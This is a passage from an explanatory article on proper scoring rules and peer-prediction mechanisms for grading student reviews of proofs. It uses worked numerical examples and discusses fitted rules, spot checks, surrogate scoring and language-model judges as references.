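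Suppose the base case is the only criterion and its prior is 0.2. The problem is then to minimize the average of (S(r, θ) − s)² over six numbers between 0 and 1, subject to the six properness inequalities for the know-it-or-not case. In the example below, only one of them affects the result. It requires that a student who knows nothing expects at least as much from abstaining as from calling the base case sound:

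0.2·S(⊥, 1) + 0.8·S(⊥, 0) ≥ 0.2·S(0, 1) + 0.8·S(0, 0).

Without the six inequalities, the best value for each combination would be the instructor's average mark for reviews with that combination. The inequalities change these values only if the averages would reward dishonesty. Here is an invented example with 100 reviews.

| Student's report | Base case | Reviews | Instructor's average | Fitted score |
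|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Flawed | 8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Abstain | Flawed | 8 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Sound | Flawed | 4 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Flawed | Sound | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Abstain | Sound | 32 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Sound | Sound | 40 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The instructor's marks reward bluffing. A student who hasn't read the proof has an expected score of 0.66 for abstaining and 0.70 for calling the base case sound. The fit raises the scores for abstaining and lowers those for "sound" until both have an expected score of 0.68. The score for a missed flaw changes most because only four reviews contain one, so changing it adds little to the total error.

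In this example, the fitted rule stays close to the instructor's marks, but it would have to depart much further from those of an instructor who gave less credit for abstaining. If the instructor gave 0.40 for abstaining in both states and the other averages stayed the same, bluffing would have an advantage of 0.30 over abstaining. The fit would then raise the score for abstaining to 0.55, lower the score for correctly calling the base case sound to 0.68, and lower the score for a missed flaw to about 0.01. The root-mean-square change over the 100 reviews would be 1.3 marks out of ten. How closely a proper rule can match an instructor's marks therefore depends partly on how much those marks reward guessing.

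### Why a computer can find the best fit

Lu and colleagues show that the problem is *convex*, which means that a search can't get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Each review's total is a sum of some of the unknown values, so it is linear in them. The average squared error is therefore convex, because it averages squares of linear expressions. The properness conditions are linear inequalities because the prior is a known number. If two sets of values satisfy them, so does any mixture of the two. A designer can therefore start with any proper rule and keep moving towards a smaller error. Lu and colleagues do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the values in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

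The total stays within its limits if the highest values for the criteria add up to at most 1 and the lowest add up to at least 0. These conditions keep the problem convex, and they spare the designer from checking every combination of reports and states. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations with four criteria and more than two billion with twelve.

The argument doesn't carry over to max-over-separate. Changing that rule's values can change which criterion counts, so a review's score can switch from one criterion's value to another's. The error may then have several low points, and a search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. This is one reason Lu and colleagues search only among rules that add up separate scores, even though max-over-separate can give stronger incentives to read.

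### Which criteria the fitted rule treats as important

An instructor can look at the fitted values to see which criteria affect the marks. If a criterion doesn't matter, its three reports score almost the same in each state, so its expected-score curve is nearly straight and a student gains almost nothing by learning the answer. The curve for a criterion that matters a lot bends sharply at the prior, and the gain from full knowledge measures the size of the bend. In the invented example, this gain is 0.81 − 0.68 = 0.13, compared with 0.2 under the V-shaped rule. The fitted rule rewards reading only about two thirds as strongly because it was fitted to an instructor's marks, which don't reward reading more than that.

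Lu and colleagues plot these curves for their assignment on how fast functions grow. The curves for "part A details are clear" and "submission well-structured" are almost straight, while those for "Part A is sound" and "Part B is correct" bend more. Most instructors would expect this difference, and it fixes a problem with weighting all criteria equally, which lets several minor remarks about clarity outweigh a mathematical error.

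The fit also handles duplicates better than a simple average does. If the list contains two wordings of "the base case is flawed", the fit sets their combined effect on the total, so the base case doesn't automatically count double. But the fit has no good way to divide that effect between the two wordings, and could give one a sharply bent curve and the other a flat one. This may have happened in Lu and colleagues' example, where "solution omits details" has a strongly bent curve and "part A details are clear" has an almost straight one. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that an instructor doesn't care about a criterion, especially when the list contains a similar one.

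Scores fitted to rare answers are also less reliable. In the invented example, the score for a missed flaw depends on just four reviews. If one of them were excellent in other respects, the instructor's high mark for it would make missing the flaw look less serious.

### How closely the fitted scores match

Lu and colleagues tested the Aligned Scoring Rule on data from 22 assignments in the two larger classes from the 2024 test. They used both the instructor's scores and a language model's scores as references. This *model judge*, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5, compared each student's review with the instructor's and gave the student's review a mark from 0 to 10.

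The errors in the table are average squared differences on the ten-point scale. The constant gives every review the average reference score, and both unfitted rules use V-shaped scores.

| Method | Error, instructor | Correlation, instructor | Error, model judge | Correlation, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Scoring Rule | 1.730 | 0.717 | 2.003 | 0.705 |
| Best constant | 3.741 | none | 4.136 | none |
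| Unfitted average | 9.541 | 0.294 | 7.053 | 0.328 |
| Unfitted max-over-separate | 18.360 | 0.213 | 17.069 | 0.246 |

The fitted rule typically differs from the instructor's mark by about 1.3 points, and the constant by about 1.9. The fit therefore removes a little over half of the squared error, but a single review's mark is still often off by a point or more.

The errors of the unfitted rules exaggerate how poorly they match the instructor, because the scales differ. A V-shaped score of 0.5 means that the student said nothing useful, but an instructor may well give such a review seven out of ten. Stretching and shifting the averaged scores to fit the instructor's scale would keep them proper and reduce their error to about 3.4, only slightly better than the constant. Correlations are a fairer comparison because this rescaling doesn't affect them, and the fitted rule's correlation is much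 higher.

### Why 0.65 and 0.29 can describe similar scores

The unfitted average has a correlation of 0.294 in this table, but the filtered average reached 0.65 in the same two classes in the 2024 test. Most of this gap could be because Wu and Hartline averaged each student's scores over the course before ranking the students, whereas Lu and colleagues compare scores review by review.

Averaging each student's scores over several reviews removes much of the noise, which raises the correlation between the scheme's scores and the instructor's without changing any individual score. Suppose a quarter of the variance in both sets of scores comes from the student's general ability as a reviewer, and the rest is noise that is independent across reviews and between the two sets. The correlation between individual scores is then 0.25. If each student writes twelve reviews, averaging divides the variance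 of the noise by twelve, from 0.75 to 0.0625, and the correlation between the students' averages is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8.

The fitted rule's 0.717 should therefore be compared with the unfitted average's 0.294, which Lu and colleagues calculated on the same reviews in the same way. Their review-by-review rank correlations are 0.622 for the fitted rule and 0.301 for the unfitted average. The 0.717 shouldn't be read as a small improvement on 0.65, because the two papers calculated their correlations differently and used different language models to read the reviews.

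The most relevant correlation depends on how the instructor uses the scores. If the scores count towards a course grade, the correlation between students' averages is more relevant, because errors on single reviews partly cancel over a term. The correlation between individual scores is more relevant if students see a score after each review and learn from it.

### Testing a rule on the reviews used to fit it

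A fitted rule should match the reviews used to fit it better than it matches new ones, so researchers usually fit the rule to some of the reviews and measure its error on the rest. Lu and colleagues, in their paper of July 2025, describe no such split, and they calculate the constant baseline from what they call "the training data". Their results therefore probably come from the same reviews they used to fit the rule.

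This could make a large difference. Each assignment has its own criteria, so it needs its own fit. With 10 to 12 criteria, there are 60 to 72 values to fit, but an assignment has only about 23 reviews. The properness conditions and the limits on the total restrict the values. These restrictions clearly have some effect, because without them so many values could often match 23 scores exactly, and the actual error is well above zero.

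Even so, a fit with modest freedom could produce an error this low by chance. If the instructor's scores were random numbers, a fit with one freely chosen number for each of twelve criteria, plus a constant, would reduce the squared error on 23 reviews by 12/22, or 55%, on average, compared with the constant alone. The Aligned Scoring Rule reduces it by 54%.

One source of this freedom is that the designer can add to a proper rule an amount that depends only on the state, not on what the student wrote. The rule stays proper because the student can't change the state. In the invented example, a student who abstains gets 0.52 if the base case is flawed and 0.72 if it is sound. With a dozen criteria and about seven submissions per assignment, the fit could use these amounts to give each submission its own average mark, as far as the limits on the total allow. If the instructor's scores were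 random, differences between the submissions' averages would account for about a quarter of the variance. Matching those averages would give a correlation of around 0.5 without using the content of any review.

The fitted rule could also be unfair to students. From the totals, each student appears to have reviewed one submission per assignment. If the instructor happened to mark the reviews of one proof harshly, the rule could give lower marks to everyone who is assigned a similar proof to review.

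Lu and colleagues also show that the line that best predicts the instructor's scores from the fitted ones is almost the identity, so where the fitted score is 7, the instructor's scores average about 7. They take this as a sign of a good fit, but a least-squares fit produces such a line almost automatically on its own data. If stretching or shifting all the fitted scores would bring them closer to the instructor's, the fit would already include that change, since neither operation makes a rule improper. (The limits on the total can prevent this, which may be why the line isn't exactly the identity.) On new reviews, an overfitted rule would usually produce a flatter line, because its high scores would be too high and its low scores too low.

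The model judge reads both reviews in full, and its scores have a correlation of 0.554 with the instructor's. The fitted rule uses only a list of yes, no and no mention, but its scores have a correlation of 0.717. Part of this lead may be real, since the fit can learn what this instructor cares about on each assignment and the judge can't. But overfitting could also produce such a lead, which is another reason for caution.

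The fitted rule may still be useful. The unfitted average can't overfit the instructor's scores because it never uses them, and it still has a correlation of 0.294, so the answers on the criteria do contain information about quality. How much fitting adds on new reviews is unknown, and an overfitted rule could do worse than the unfitted one.

A good test would leave out all the reviews of one submission, fit the rule to the remaining reviews, score the ones left out, and repeat this for each submission. Leaving out one review at a time would make the test too easy, because the submission's average mark could still be inferred from its other reviews. The designer could also fit fewer numbers. Keeping the V-shaped scores and fitting only a weight for each criterion would leave 10 to 12 numbers per assignment. Using one weight for correctness and one for clarity across all assignments would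 leave two numbers to estimate from all 516 reviews.

### Using a model's scores as the target

Fitting the rule to a model judge could help with the shortage of data, because a model can score as many reviews as the designer can collect or generate. Lu and colleagues argue that its scores can replace those of instructors, which are costly and noisy. The correlation of 0.554 between the model's scores and the instructor's is only moderate support for this, because the two share about 31% of their variance. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the instructor's marks, but the correlation can't show how much. Agreement also depends on the model, and was lower when Lu and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4.1.

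Another weakness of the results for the model judge is that the same Gemini model scores the reviews and reads the students' answers on each criterion. If it misinterprets a student's remark, the report and the target score may contain the same mistake, and the fitted rule would then agree with the judge partly because of that shared error. Using different models for the two tasks would reduce this problem.

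### What survives when a proper rule imitates an improper score

The incentive for honesty doesn't depend on how good the fit is. The designer imposes the properness conditions exactly, so even a badly overfitted rule, or one fitted to a careless instructor's marks, is proper as long as the prior is right and the model reads the reviews correctly. Overfitting can still make the scores unfair.

The margin between abstaining and guessing can be very thin, though. In the invented example, the scores are adjusted only until bluffing has no advantage, so calling the base case sound without reading has the same expected score as abstaining. If only 15% of the base cases are flawed and students know it, the bluff gains them about 0.016. Such ties are common in fitted rules, because whenever the instructor's marks reward guessing, the closest proper rule lies at the limit of what is proper. The designer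 can require abstaining to beat guessing by, say, 0.02. The conditions remain linear, so the problem is no harder to solve, and the fit gets only slightly worse.

Misreadings by the model are also a greater risk than under the ordinary V-shaped rule, which still works with an error rate of up to one half if the model recognises silence correctly. With the fitted scores in the example, a student who knows that the base case is sound has a higher expected score by leaving it out if the model reads "sound" as "flawed" more than 17% of the time. A designer who fits a rule should recalculate these limits from the fitted values.

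The fitted rule can't reproduce anything in the instructor's judgement that the list of answers leaves out. Suppose one student writes "the base case is wrong", and another writes that the formula gives 2 for n = 1 when it should give 1, and suggests a correction. The second review is much more useful, and most instructors would give it a higher mark, but both students report the same answer and get the same score. The model judge is instructed to assess whether a review covers each of the instructor's points, is accurate, and goes into enough depth. A rule whose only inputs are yes, no and no mention can reward coverage and accuracy, but it can reward depth only indirectly, if students who explain more also get more answers right.

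Another advantage of the fitted score is that it depends only on the recorded answers. Padding, flattery and a confident tone can raise the mark an instructor or a model judge gives, but they can't raise the fitted score unless they change one of those answers.

Students wrote the reviews in the data for an instructor who marked by hand, and they may write differently once a fitted rule determines their marks. Those who used to call every base case sound might stop commenting on it, and those who used to explain their criticisms might just list their verdicts. The instructor's average mark for reviews that say "the base case is wrong" would then fall, because fewer of them would explain why. The rule would still be proper, but its scores would no longer match what the instructor thinks of the reviews, so the instructor would have to keep scoring some reviews by hand each term and refit the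 rule from time to time.

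## Scoring against a reference that may be wrong or missing

Every score so far depends on an instructor's review of the same proof. That review may be missing or wrong for three different reasons, and the reason determines what a score can mean.

Checking every text may take too long. Anyone who knows induction can put n = 1 into the formula, but an instructor with 300 proofs may not have time to do it 300 times. The instructor can still find the correct answer for any one proof, so a score can measure accuracy as long as the instructor checks some of them.

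The checker may also be less able than the evaluator. Suppose an induction step fails only in one odd case, and a student notices this but the teaching assistant doesn't. A correct answer exists, but the score measures agreement with somebody who gets it wrong, probably on the hardest proofs. (People who train an AI model against a weaker judge have the same problem.)

Finally, some criteria have no answer beyond what readers think. Clarity may be one of them. The instructor can still define a state to score against, such as the opinion of one reader drawn at random. An evaluator who expects six in ten readers to find the writing unclear then gets the best expected score by reporting a probability of 0.6, and the score measures how well the evaluator predicts readers' opinions.

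### Belief about the flaw and belief about the instructor

If the state comes from an instructor's review, a proper rule rewards evaluators for reporting their true belief about what the instructor will say, which can differ greatly from their belief about the proof.

Suppose a reviewer is certain that a base case is flawed, but instructors catch flaws this subtle only 10% of the time. Instructors flag the base case in 20% of submissions, and the scheme counts an unflagged base case as approved. Under the V-shaped scores for a prior of 0.2, the reviewer can expect the following:

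| Report | Score if the instructor flags it (10%) | Score if not (90%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 1 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not flawed | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |

The reviewer does best to write that the base case is fine. The rule is still proper, because the reviewer's true belief that the instructor will flag this base case is 0.1, below the prior. Asking for a probability doesn't help, because under the quadratic rule the reviewer would report 0.1, which an instructor would naturally read as near-certainty that the base case is sound.

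In general, reporting a real flaw raises the expected score under these rules only if the instructor catches flaws of that kind more than 20% of the time. The reports therefore leave out the flaws that the instructor usually misses and most needs to hear about.

Lu and colleagues give the reviewer 0.5 whenever the instructor is silent. That rule would help here, because reporting the flaw would then have an expected score of 0.55 and denying it 0.45. But if the instructor writes "the base case is fine", the situation in the table applies again.

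### Checking a random sample

When checking is possible but takes a lot of work, the instructor can check at random. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses a simple version for peer grading. With probability p, a teaching assistant grades the same proof, and the reviewer's reward depends on how well the two judgements agree. Otherwise the reviewer gets a fixed reward.

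The reviewer's answers affect the score only if a check takes place, so the gain from reading is p times the gain under full checking. In the base case, the gain under full checking is 0.2 with the V-shaped rule. A reviewer who considers the effort of reading equivalent to a loss of 0.05 in score will therefore read only if p is at least 0.25. With the quadratic rule, the gain is 0.16, so p must be at least 0.31.

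The instructor can check less often by scaling up the scores for the reports they do check. Suppose they check a report with probability p, and the reviewer gets the usual score divided by p if they check and zero otherwise. Every report then has the same expected score as under full checking, so reviewers who care only about their average score have the same reasons to read and be honest. This works even if p depends on the report. An instructor might recheck every proof that a reviewer calls flawed and a random tenth of the others, and multiply the scores for that tenth by ten.

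The drawback is that scores depend much more on luck. Under full checking, the V-shaped scores of a reviewer who knows every answer average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the instructor checks one report in ten, the reviewer scores 10 or 6.25 on a checked report and 0 on any other, and the standard deviation rises to 2.15. The instructor can lower the standard deviation to 0.76 by giving every report 0.5 and adding, for checked reports, ten times the V-shaped score's difference from 0.5. But a reviewer who misses a flaw in a checked report then scores −4.5.

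Both versions can produce scores outside the 0-to-1 range used for marks. Rescaling them to fit reduces the gain from reading to 0.02, the same as checking one review in ten without any scaling. Averaging over several reviews reduces the effect of luck, but a student who writes twelve reviews still has a 28% chance that the instructor checks none of them.

Scaling works better with money, because a large occasional payment is possible. Expected payments stay the same, and checking only one time in ten cuts the cost of checking by nine tenths. With large fines, even rarer checks would be enough, with no increase in pay, but *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that pay usually can't fall below zero.

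They therefore concentrate on tournaments, which rank workers by score and pay according to rank. In their simplest example, two workers compete for one prize. The prize needed to induce a given effort is proportional to the standard deviation of the workers' scores, so if sparser checking doubles the standard deviation, the prize must double. Checking less therefore saves the instructor money on checks but raises the prize. More checking stops saving money once the prize only just compensates the workers for their effort.

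### Comparing other schemes with spot checks

Xu and colleagues also use spot checks to measure other schemes. The *spot-check equivalence* of a scheme is the share of tasks that an error-free spot check would have to examine to motivate people equally well. A scheme with a value of 0 is no better than paying at random, and one with a value of 1 is as good as checking every task.

A designer with a test set that has known answers can estimate this share from the correlation between workers' scores and the true quality of their work. Without known answers, the designer can deliberately degrade some of the reports and measure how far their scores fall relative to the ordinary spread of scores. Xu and colleagues prove that the two methods agree when there are many workers and both quality and scores are roughly normally distributed.

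They simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 items, with five workers per item. When effort was fairly high, paying workers for matching one another was worth more than checking 60% of the items, but it was worth much less when everyone made little effort. But the simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who made no effort saw only random noise. Gao and colleagues assume instead that people who skip the work can all agree on something visible at a glance, such as the formatting. They find that adding payments for agreement doesn't reduce the number of checks needed in the schemes they examine.

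The two papers also disagree about whether a minimum checking probability is meaningful. Gao and colleagues keep the reward for a checked report fixed, and Xu and colleagues object that scaling it up can make the minimum arbitrarily small. That is a good objection for paid work, but course marks have a maximum, so a fixed reward is the more realistic assumption there. Xu and colleagues leave bounded rewards to future research.

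### Correcting for a reference with known error rates

*Surrogate Scoring Rules*, by Liu, Wang and Chen, shows how to adjust reviewers' scores when the instructor's reviews contain mistakes at a known rate. After the adjustment, each reviewer gets, on average, the score they would have got against the correct answers. The method comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to train models on mislabelled data.

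Let m be the probability that the instructor misses a real flaw, and f the probability that the instructor flags a sound base case. S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) are the scores that report r should get if the base case is truly flawed or truly sound. The designer needs two new scores, T(r, 1) for when the instructor flags the base case and T(r, 0) for when the instructor doesn't. Their averages must come out right in both cases:

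(1 − m)·T(r, 1) + m·T(r, 0) = S(r, 1),

f·T(r, 1) + (1 − f)·T(r, 0) = S(r, 0).

These are two linear equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

T(r, 1) = [(1 − f)·S(r, 1) − m·S(r, 0)] / (1 − m − f),

T(r, 0) = [(1 − m)·S(r, 0) − f·S(r, 1)] / (1 − m − f).

If the instructor misses 30% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound base cases, the quadratic scores for a prior of 0.2 become the following.

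| Report | Instructor flags it | Instructor doesn't | Average if truly flawed | Average if truly sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.5 | −0.17 | 1 | 0 |
| No | −0.5 | 1.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstain | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 0.96 |

When the reviewer says "yes" and the instructor agrees, the reviewer scores 1.5 rather than 1. The extra 0.5 makes up for the 30% of real flaws that the instructor misses, where the reviewer's "yes" scores −0.17. The last two columns are the ordinary quadratic scores, so the reviewer again does best by reporting their true belief about the proof.

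The correction makes the scores more variable. The gap between the two possible scores for a report grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m − f), here 1.67. If m + f equals 1, the instructor flags flawed and sound base cases equally often, so the reviews contain no information about the truth and no correction is possible.

The corrected scores run from −0.5 to 1.5, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 halves the gain from full knowledge, from 0.16 to 0.08. An instructor who mainly wants reviewers to read could use the V-shaped rule without any correction, since it still works despite these errors, as it does when a model misreads the instructor. With its corner at 0.22, the share of base cases that the instructor now flags, the gain from full knowledge is 0.12. The correction is more useful if reviewers report probabilities or if the scores are meant to measure accuracy.

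The correction doesn't help the reviewer who has found the subtle flaw. The instructor flags that base case with probability 0.1, the same as if it were sound, so the corrected scores average 0 for reporting the flaw and 1 for denying it. Liu, Wang and Chen exclude this case by assuming that, given the truth about the proof, the reviewer's evidence contains no further information about the instructor's mistakes. A reviewer who knows that a flaw is hard to see has such information. The correction can therefore compensate for an instructor's random mistakes, but not for a kind of flaw the instructor usually misses. Treating subtle flaws as a separate class wouldn't help, because their miss rate of 0.9 and the false-alarm rate of 0.1 add up to 1.

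### Where the error rates come from

The most direct way to estimate the error rates is to have a panel of experts recheck a sample of the instructor's reviews. If that is too expensive, someone can plant flaws in sound proofs and see how many the instructor finds. But this measures the miss rate only for the kinds of flaw that people think to plant.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show that error rates can also be estimated from how often people agree, without any known answers. They use the evaluators' own reports, but the calculation is the same for three teaching assistants who read every base case independently. Suppose each assistant flags 22% of the proofs, any two both flag 10.6%, and all three flag 6.94%. Let π be the share of base cases that are truly flawed, and let x and y be the probabilities that an assistant flags a flawed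 one and a sound one. Then

πx + (1 − π)y = 0.22,

πx² + (1 − π)y² = 0.106,

πx³ + (1 − π)y³ = 0.0694.

One solution is π = 0.2, x = 0.7 and y = 0.1, which gives the error rates of 30% and 10% used above. In the only other solution, 80% of base cases are flawed and the assistants usually give the wrong answer. The instructor has to know whether fewer than half of the base cases are flawed to choose between the two solutions, and cannot choose if exactly half are flawed.

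This method needs far more data than most courses have. With eight proofs, all three assistants would flag the same base case less than once on average. Errors in the estimates also distort the reports. If the instructor estimates the miss rate at 40% when it is 30%, an evaluator who believes that a flaw has probability 0.5 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.6.

The assistants' mistakes must also be independent, which is a much stronger requirement. Suppose every assistant flags the obvious half of the flaws, none flags the subtle half, and there are no false alarms. If 20% of base cases are flawed, every assistant flags the same 10%. The equations then give a miss rate of zero even though each assistant misses half of the flaws, because agreement can't reveal a weakness that all the assistants share.

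Liu and colleagues tested their method on 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers. They used other participants' answers as the reference and compared the corrected scores with scores against the true answers. The two rose and fell together, but the corrected scores made people's errors look about 20% smaller than they were. Shared mistakes could be one reason, since a reference that repeats a forecaster's mistake makes the forecast look accurate. The average number of answers per question also ranged from 18 to 1,301 across the sets, many more than three teaching assistants could provide. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the method, as a test, to forecasts of whether published studies will replicate, because researchers can attempt to replicate only a small fraction of them.

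A simpler alternative is to apply a proper rule directly to a stand-in for the truth. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) calls this a proxy scoring rule. The stand-in could be the share of the three assistants who flag the base case. Under the quadratic rule, the reviewer then does best by reporting the share they expect. This works if the share is right on average. With the error rates above, however, the share averages 0.7 for flawed base cases, so a reviewer who is certain of a flaw would report 0.7 instead of 1.

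### Letting a later reader or a model decide

A reference can also improve with time. Suppose a final reader sees all the reviews of a proof, rereads it and gives a probability z that the base case is flawed. The instructor then gives each earlier reviewer a score of 1 − (r − z)², where r is the probability that the reviewer reported. Reviewers maximize their expected score by reporting the value they expect z to have on average. If the final reader knows everything that the reviewer knew and weighs it correctly, this value is the reviewer's own belief, because honest posteriors average to the prior.

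The final reader can be the instructor, who may well notice a subtle flaw once a review points it out. If the review raises the instructor's chance of noticing the flaw from 10% to 90%, reporting it has an expected V-shaped score of 0.94, and the reviewer no longer has a reason to hide it.

But the earlier guarantees hold only if the reviewer can't influence the state, and now the reviewer can. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't read the proof claims that the base case is flawed. If it is, the claim leads the instructor to the flaw 90% of the time. If it isn't, the claim might still persuade the instructor that it is. With the corner of the V at 0.2, this bluff has a higher expected score than abstaining if more than 2.5% of false claims persuade the instructor. The instructor could ask a colleague to reread the base case without seeing the reviews, but the colleague would probably overlook subtle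 flaws too.

In *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (2024), a language model replaces the final reader. Participants write what they know in ordinary language, and the model's output determines both the outcome and the payments. The paper's conditions for honest reporting are that the model represents the world accurately enough and that the participants' information overlaps strongly. Strong overlap presumably matters because the model can then infer the answer without relying on any one participant.

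A model that reads proofs could also supply the states for every criterion, but reviewers can use models too. Suppose the model catches 90% of flawed base cases and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. A reviewer who always knows the truth agrees with it 94% of the time, while one who runs the same model and copies its answers agrees with it every time. Correcting for the model's error rates doesn't solve this, because the copier makes the same mistakes as the reference. Under the corrected quadratic rule, the copier averages 1.07 and the reviewer who knows the truth averages 1.

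A model can agree closely with human judgement and still be an unsafe reference. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* reports tests that included adding empty sentences and exaggerating every claim. In these tests, scores from a language-model judge correlated most strongly with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation.

All these schemes only move the trust from the instructor to somebody or something else, but that can still save work. To estimate a miss rate of about 10% to within six percentage points, an instructor needs roughly 100 flawed base cases, or about 500 proofs if one in five is flawed. After that, the model can judge thousands of similar proofs, as long as reviewers can't copy its answers. But if the instructor can't tell which of the 500 base cases are flawed, they have to trust the model without being able to measure its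 error rate.

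## Scoring evaluators against one another

Suppose two students review each proof, but nobody else checks it. *Peer prediction* scores each reviewer by how their report relates to the other's. Rewarding simple agreement is not enough, because everyone could get the full score by calling every base case sound.

Scoring reviewers by simple agreement even gives honest work a lower score. If both reviewers read each proof and each is right about the base case 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, they agree on 82% of proofs (0.9² + 0.1²). Their average score is then 0.82, compared with 1 if neither reads and both always give the same answer.

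The incentive to hide a flaw also remains, even when the other reviewer is honest. Suppose both reviewers are right only 75% of the time. Because only one base case in five is flawed, a reviewer who thinks they have found a flaw has a 0.43 probability of being right. The probability that the other reviewer also reports a flaw is then 0.46, so "not flawed" is more likely to match the other reviewer's answer.

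### Subtracting agreement across different proofs

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction in 2013. A reviewer gains a point for agreeing with the other reviewer on the same proof, but loses a point if their report on one proof matches the other reviewer's report on a different proof. The penalty measures how often the two would agree without judging the same proof.

Two reviewers who always say "not flawed" agree every time, both on the same proof and across different proofs, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two reviewers who are 90% accurate each report a flaw in 26% of proofs, made up of 18% that are flawed and 8% that are not. Their reports match with probability 0.82 on the same proof and 0.26² + 0.74² = 0.615 on different proofs, so each earns 0.82 − 0.615, or about 0.205, on average.

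The correction also helps the reviewer who is right only 75% of the time. Reviewers this accurate report flaws in 35% of proofs. After finding a flaw, the reviewer expects a score of 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 for reporting it and 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11 for denying it. Like the V-shaped rule, the correction moves the threshold from one half to the usual frequency of a yes, in this case among other reviewers.

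Let π be the share of flawed base cases, and let m and f be a reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate. If the mistakes are independent, the expected score is

2π(1 − π) × (1 − m₁ − f₁) × (1 − m₂ − f₂).

A reviewer's score is proportional to the product of the two reviewers' accuracies, each measured as the amount above 50%. When the peer is always right, a reviewer who is also always right scores 0.32 and one who is 90% accurate scores 0.256. If the peer is only 60% accurate, these scores fall to 0.064 and 0.051. The better reviewer still scores higher but has much less reason to make an effort, and a reviewer whose peer hasn't read the text gains nothing by reading it.

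Individual scores are also noisy. When peers are honest and 90% accurate, a student who has read none of the twelve proofs scores at least as high as a 90% accurate reader about a quarter of the time. An instructor can reduce this to about one time in nine by averaging the across-proof agreement over the whole class instead of using one randomly chosen pair for each report.

### The score as mutual information

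*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are independent. For the two 90% accurate reviewers, pairs of reports on the same proof differ clearly from pairs of reports on unrelated proofs.

| Pair of reports | Same proof | Different proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "flawed" | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| One of each | 18.0% | 38.5% |
| Both "not flawed" | 65.0% | 54.8% |

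The *total-variation* version of mutual information is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. Here it is 0.205, the same as the corrected agreement score. These two measures are equal for yes-or-no reports whenever reviewers agree more often on the same proof than on different ones. The better-known Shannon version averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities in the two columns, and is about 0.13 here.

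Mutual information is attractive as a score because of the *data-processing inequality*: nobody can increase the information that a report carries about something else by altering the report without looking at that thing again. If X is the honest report, Y the peer's report and σ any such alteration, then

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The proof is short for yes-or-no reports. Suppose a 90% accurate reviewer says "flawed" with probability a after finding a flaw and b after finding none. Their corrected agreement score is 0.205 × (a − b), which is largest when they report honestly (a = 1 and b = 0). A reviewer who hides half of the flaws they find scores half as much, and one who guesses at random scores zero.

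The inequality applies to text too. If a reviewer pads a review, makes it sound more confident or deletes half of it without looking at the proof again, its true mutual information with the other review cannot increase, although an estimate of it may.

But the inequality compares altered reports with a full account of what the reviewer knows, which a form may not have room for. Suppose the reviewer finds a subtle flaw that peers report only 10% of the time. Peers report a flaw in 26% of all proofs, so the reviewer expects a score of 0.10 − 0.26 = −0.16 for answering "flawed" and 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16 for "not flawed". The scheme rewards hiding the flaw, just as scoring against an inattentive instructor does. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantees of existing peer-prediction mechanisms can fail when evaluators know more than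 the form asks for.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Even if honest reporting is best for a reviewer whose peers are honest, there can be other *equilibria*, patterns of behaviour in which no reviewer gains by being the only one to change strategy. The table gives each reviewer's expected score when everyone in the class follows the same strategy. It assumes that half of the proofs are in messy handwriting, which is unrelated to the base case, and that the AI model flags 22% of proofs.

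| What everyone does | Simple agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, with 90% accuracy | 0.82 | 0.205 |
| Reads without mistakes | 1 | 0.32 |
| Always says "not flawed" | 1 | 0 |
| Reads, with 90% accuracy, and reports the opposite | 0.82 | 0.205 |
| Copies the same AI model | 1 | 0.34 |
| Says "flawed" if the handwriting is messy | 1 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for constant answers, but students who all judge by handwriting earn more than students who all read perfectly. A student who reads while the others judge by handwriting earns nothing for the extra work. Gao and colleagues found an equilibrium of this kind in peer grading, in which every grader uses an easy shortcut. No other equilibrium made any grader better off without making another worse off.

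The usual assumption in this literature is *conditional independence*, which means that once the text is fixed, one evaluator's report gives no further information about another's. This rules out talking and copying but still allows the handwriting strategy, because the handwriting is part of the text and two students can notice it separately. A stronger assumption would require the reports to be independent once the correct answer is fixed. That would exclude shared cues, but it fails exactly when students use them, because two students who go by the handwriting still agree every time among proofs with sound base cases.

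An instructor who knows the cue can calculate the corrected score separately for neat and messy proofs, which gives the handwriting strategy 1 − 1 = 0 in both groups. Kong and Schoenebeck's *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* uses this idea by asking evaluators for both the easy signal and the one that takes effort, and rewarding only the information that the easy signal doesn't supply. But an instructor can't list every feature that students might agree to use. Random checks can make such strategies riskier, but they bring back some of the instructor's work.

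### Predicting one review from another

Miller and colleagues proposed the first peer-prediction mechanism in 2005. The evaluator reports only what they found. The designer turns this report into a prediction of the peer's report and scores the prediction with the logarithmic rule, which is a proper scoring rule.

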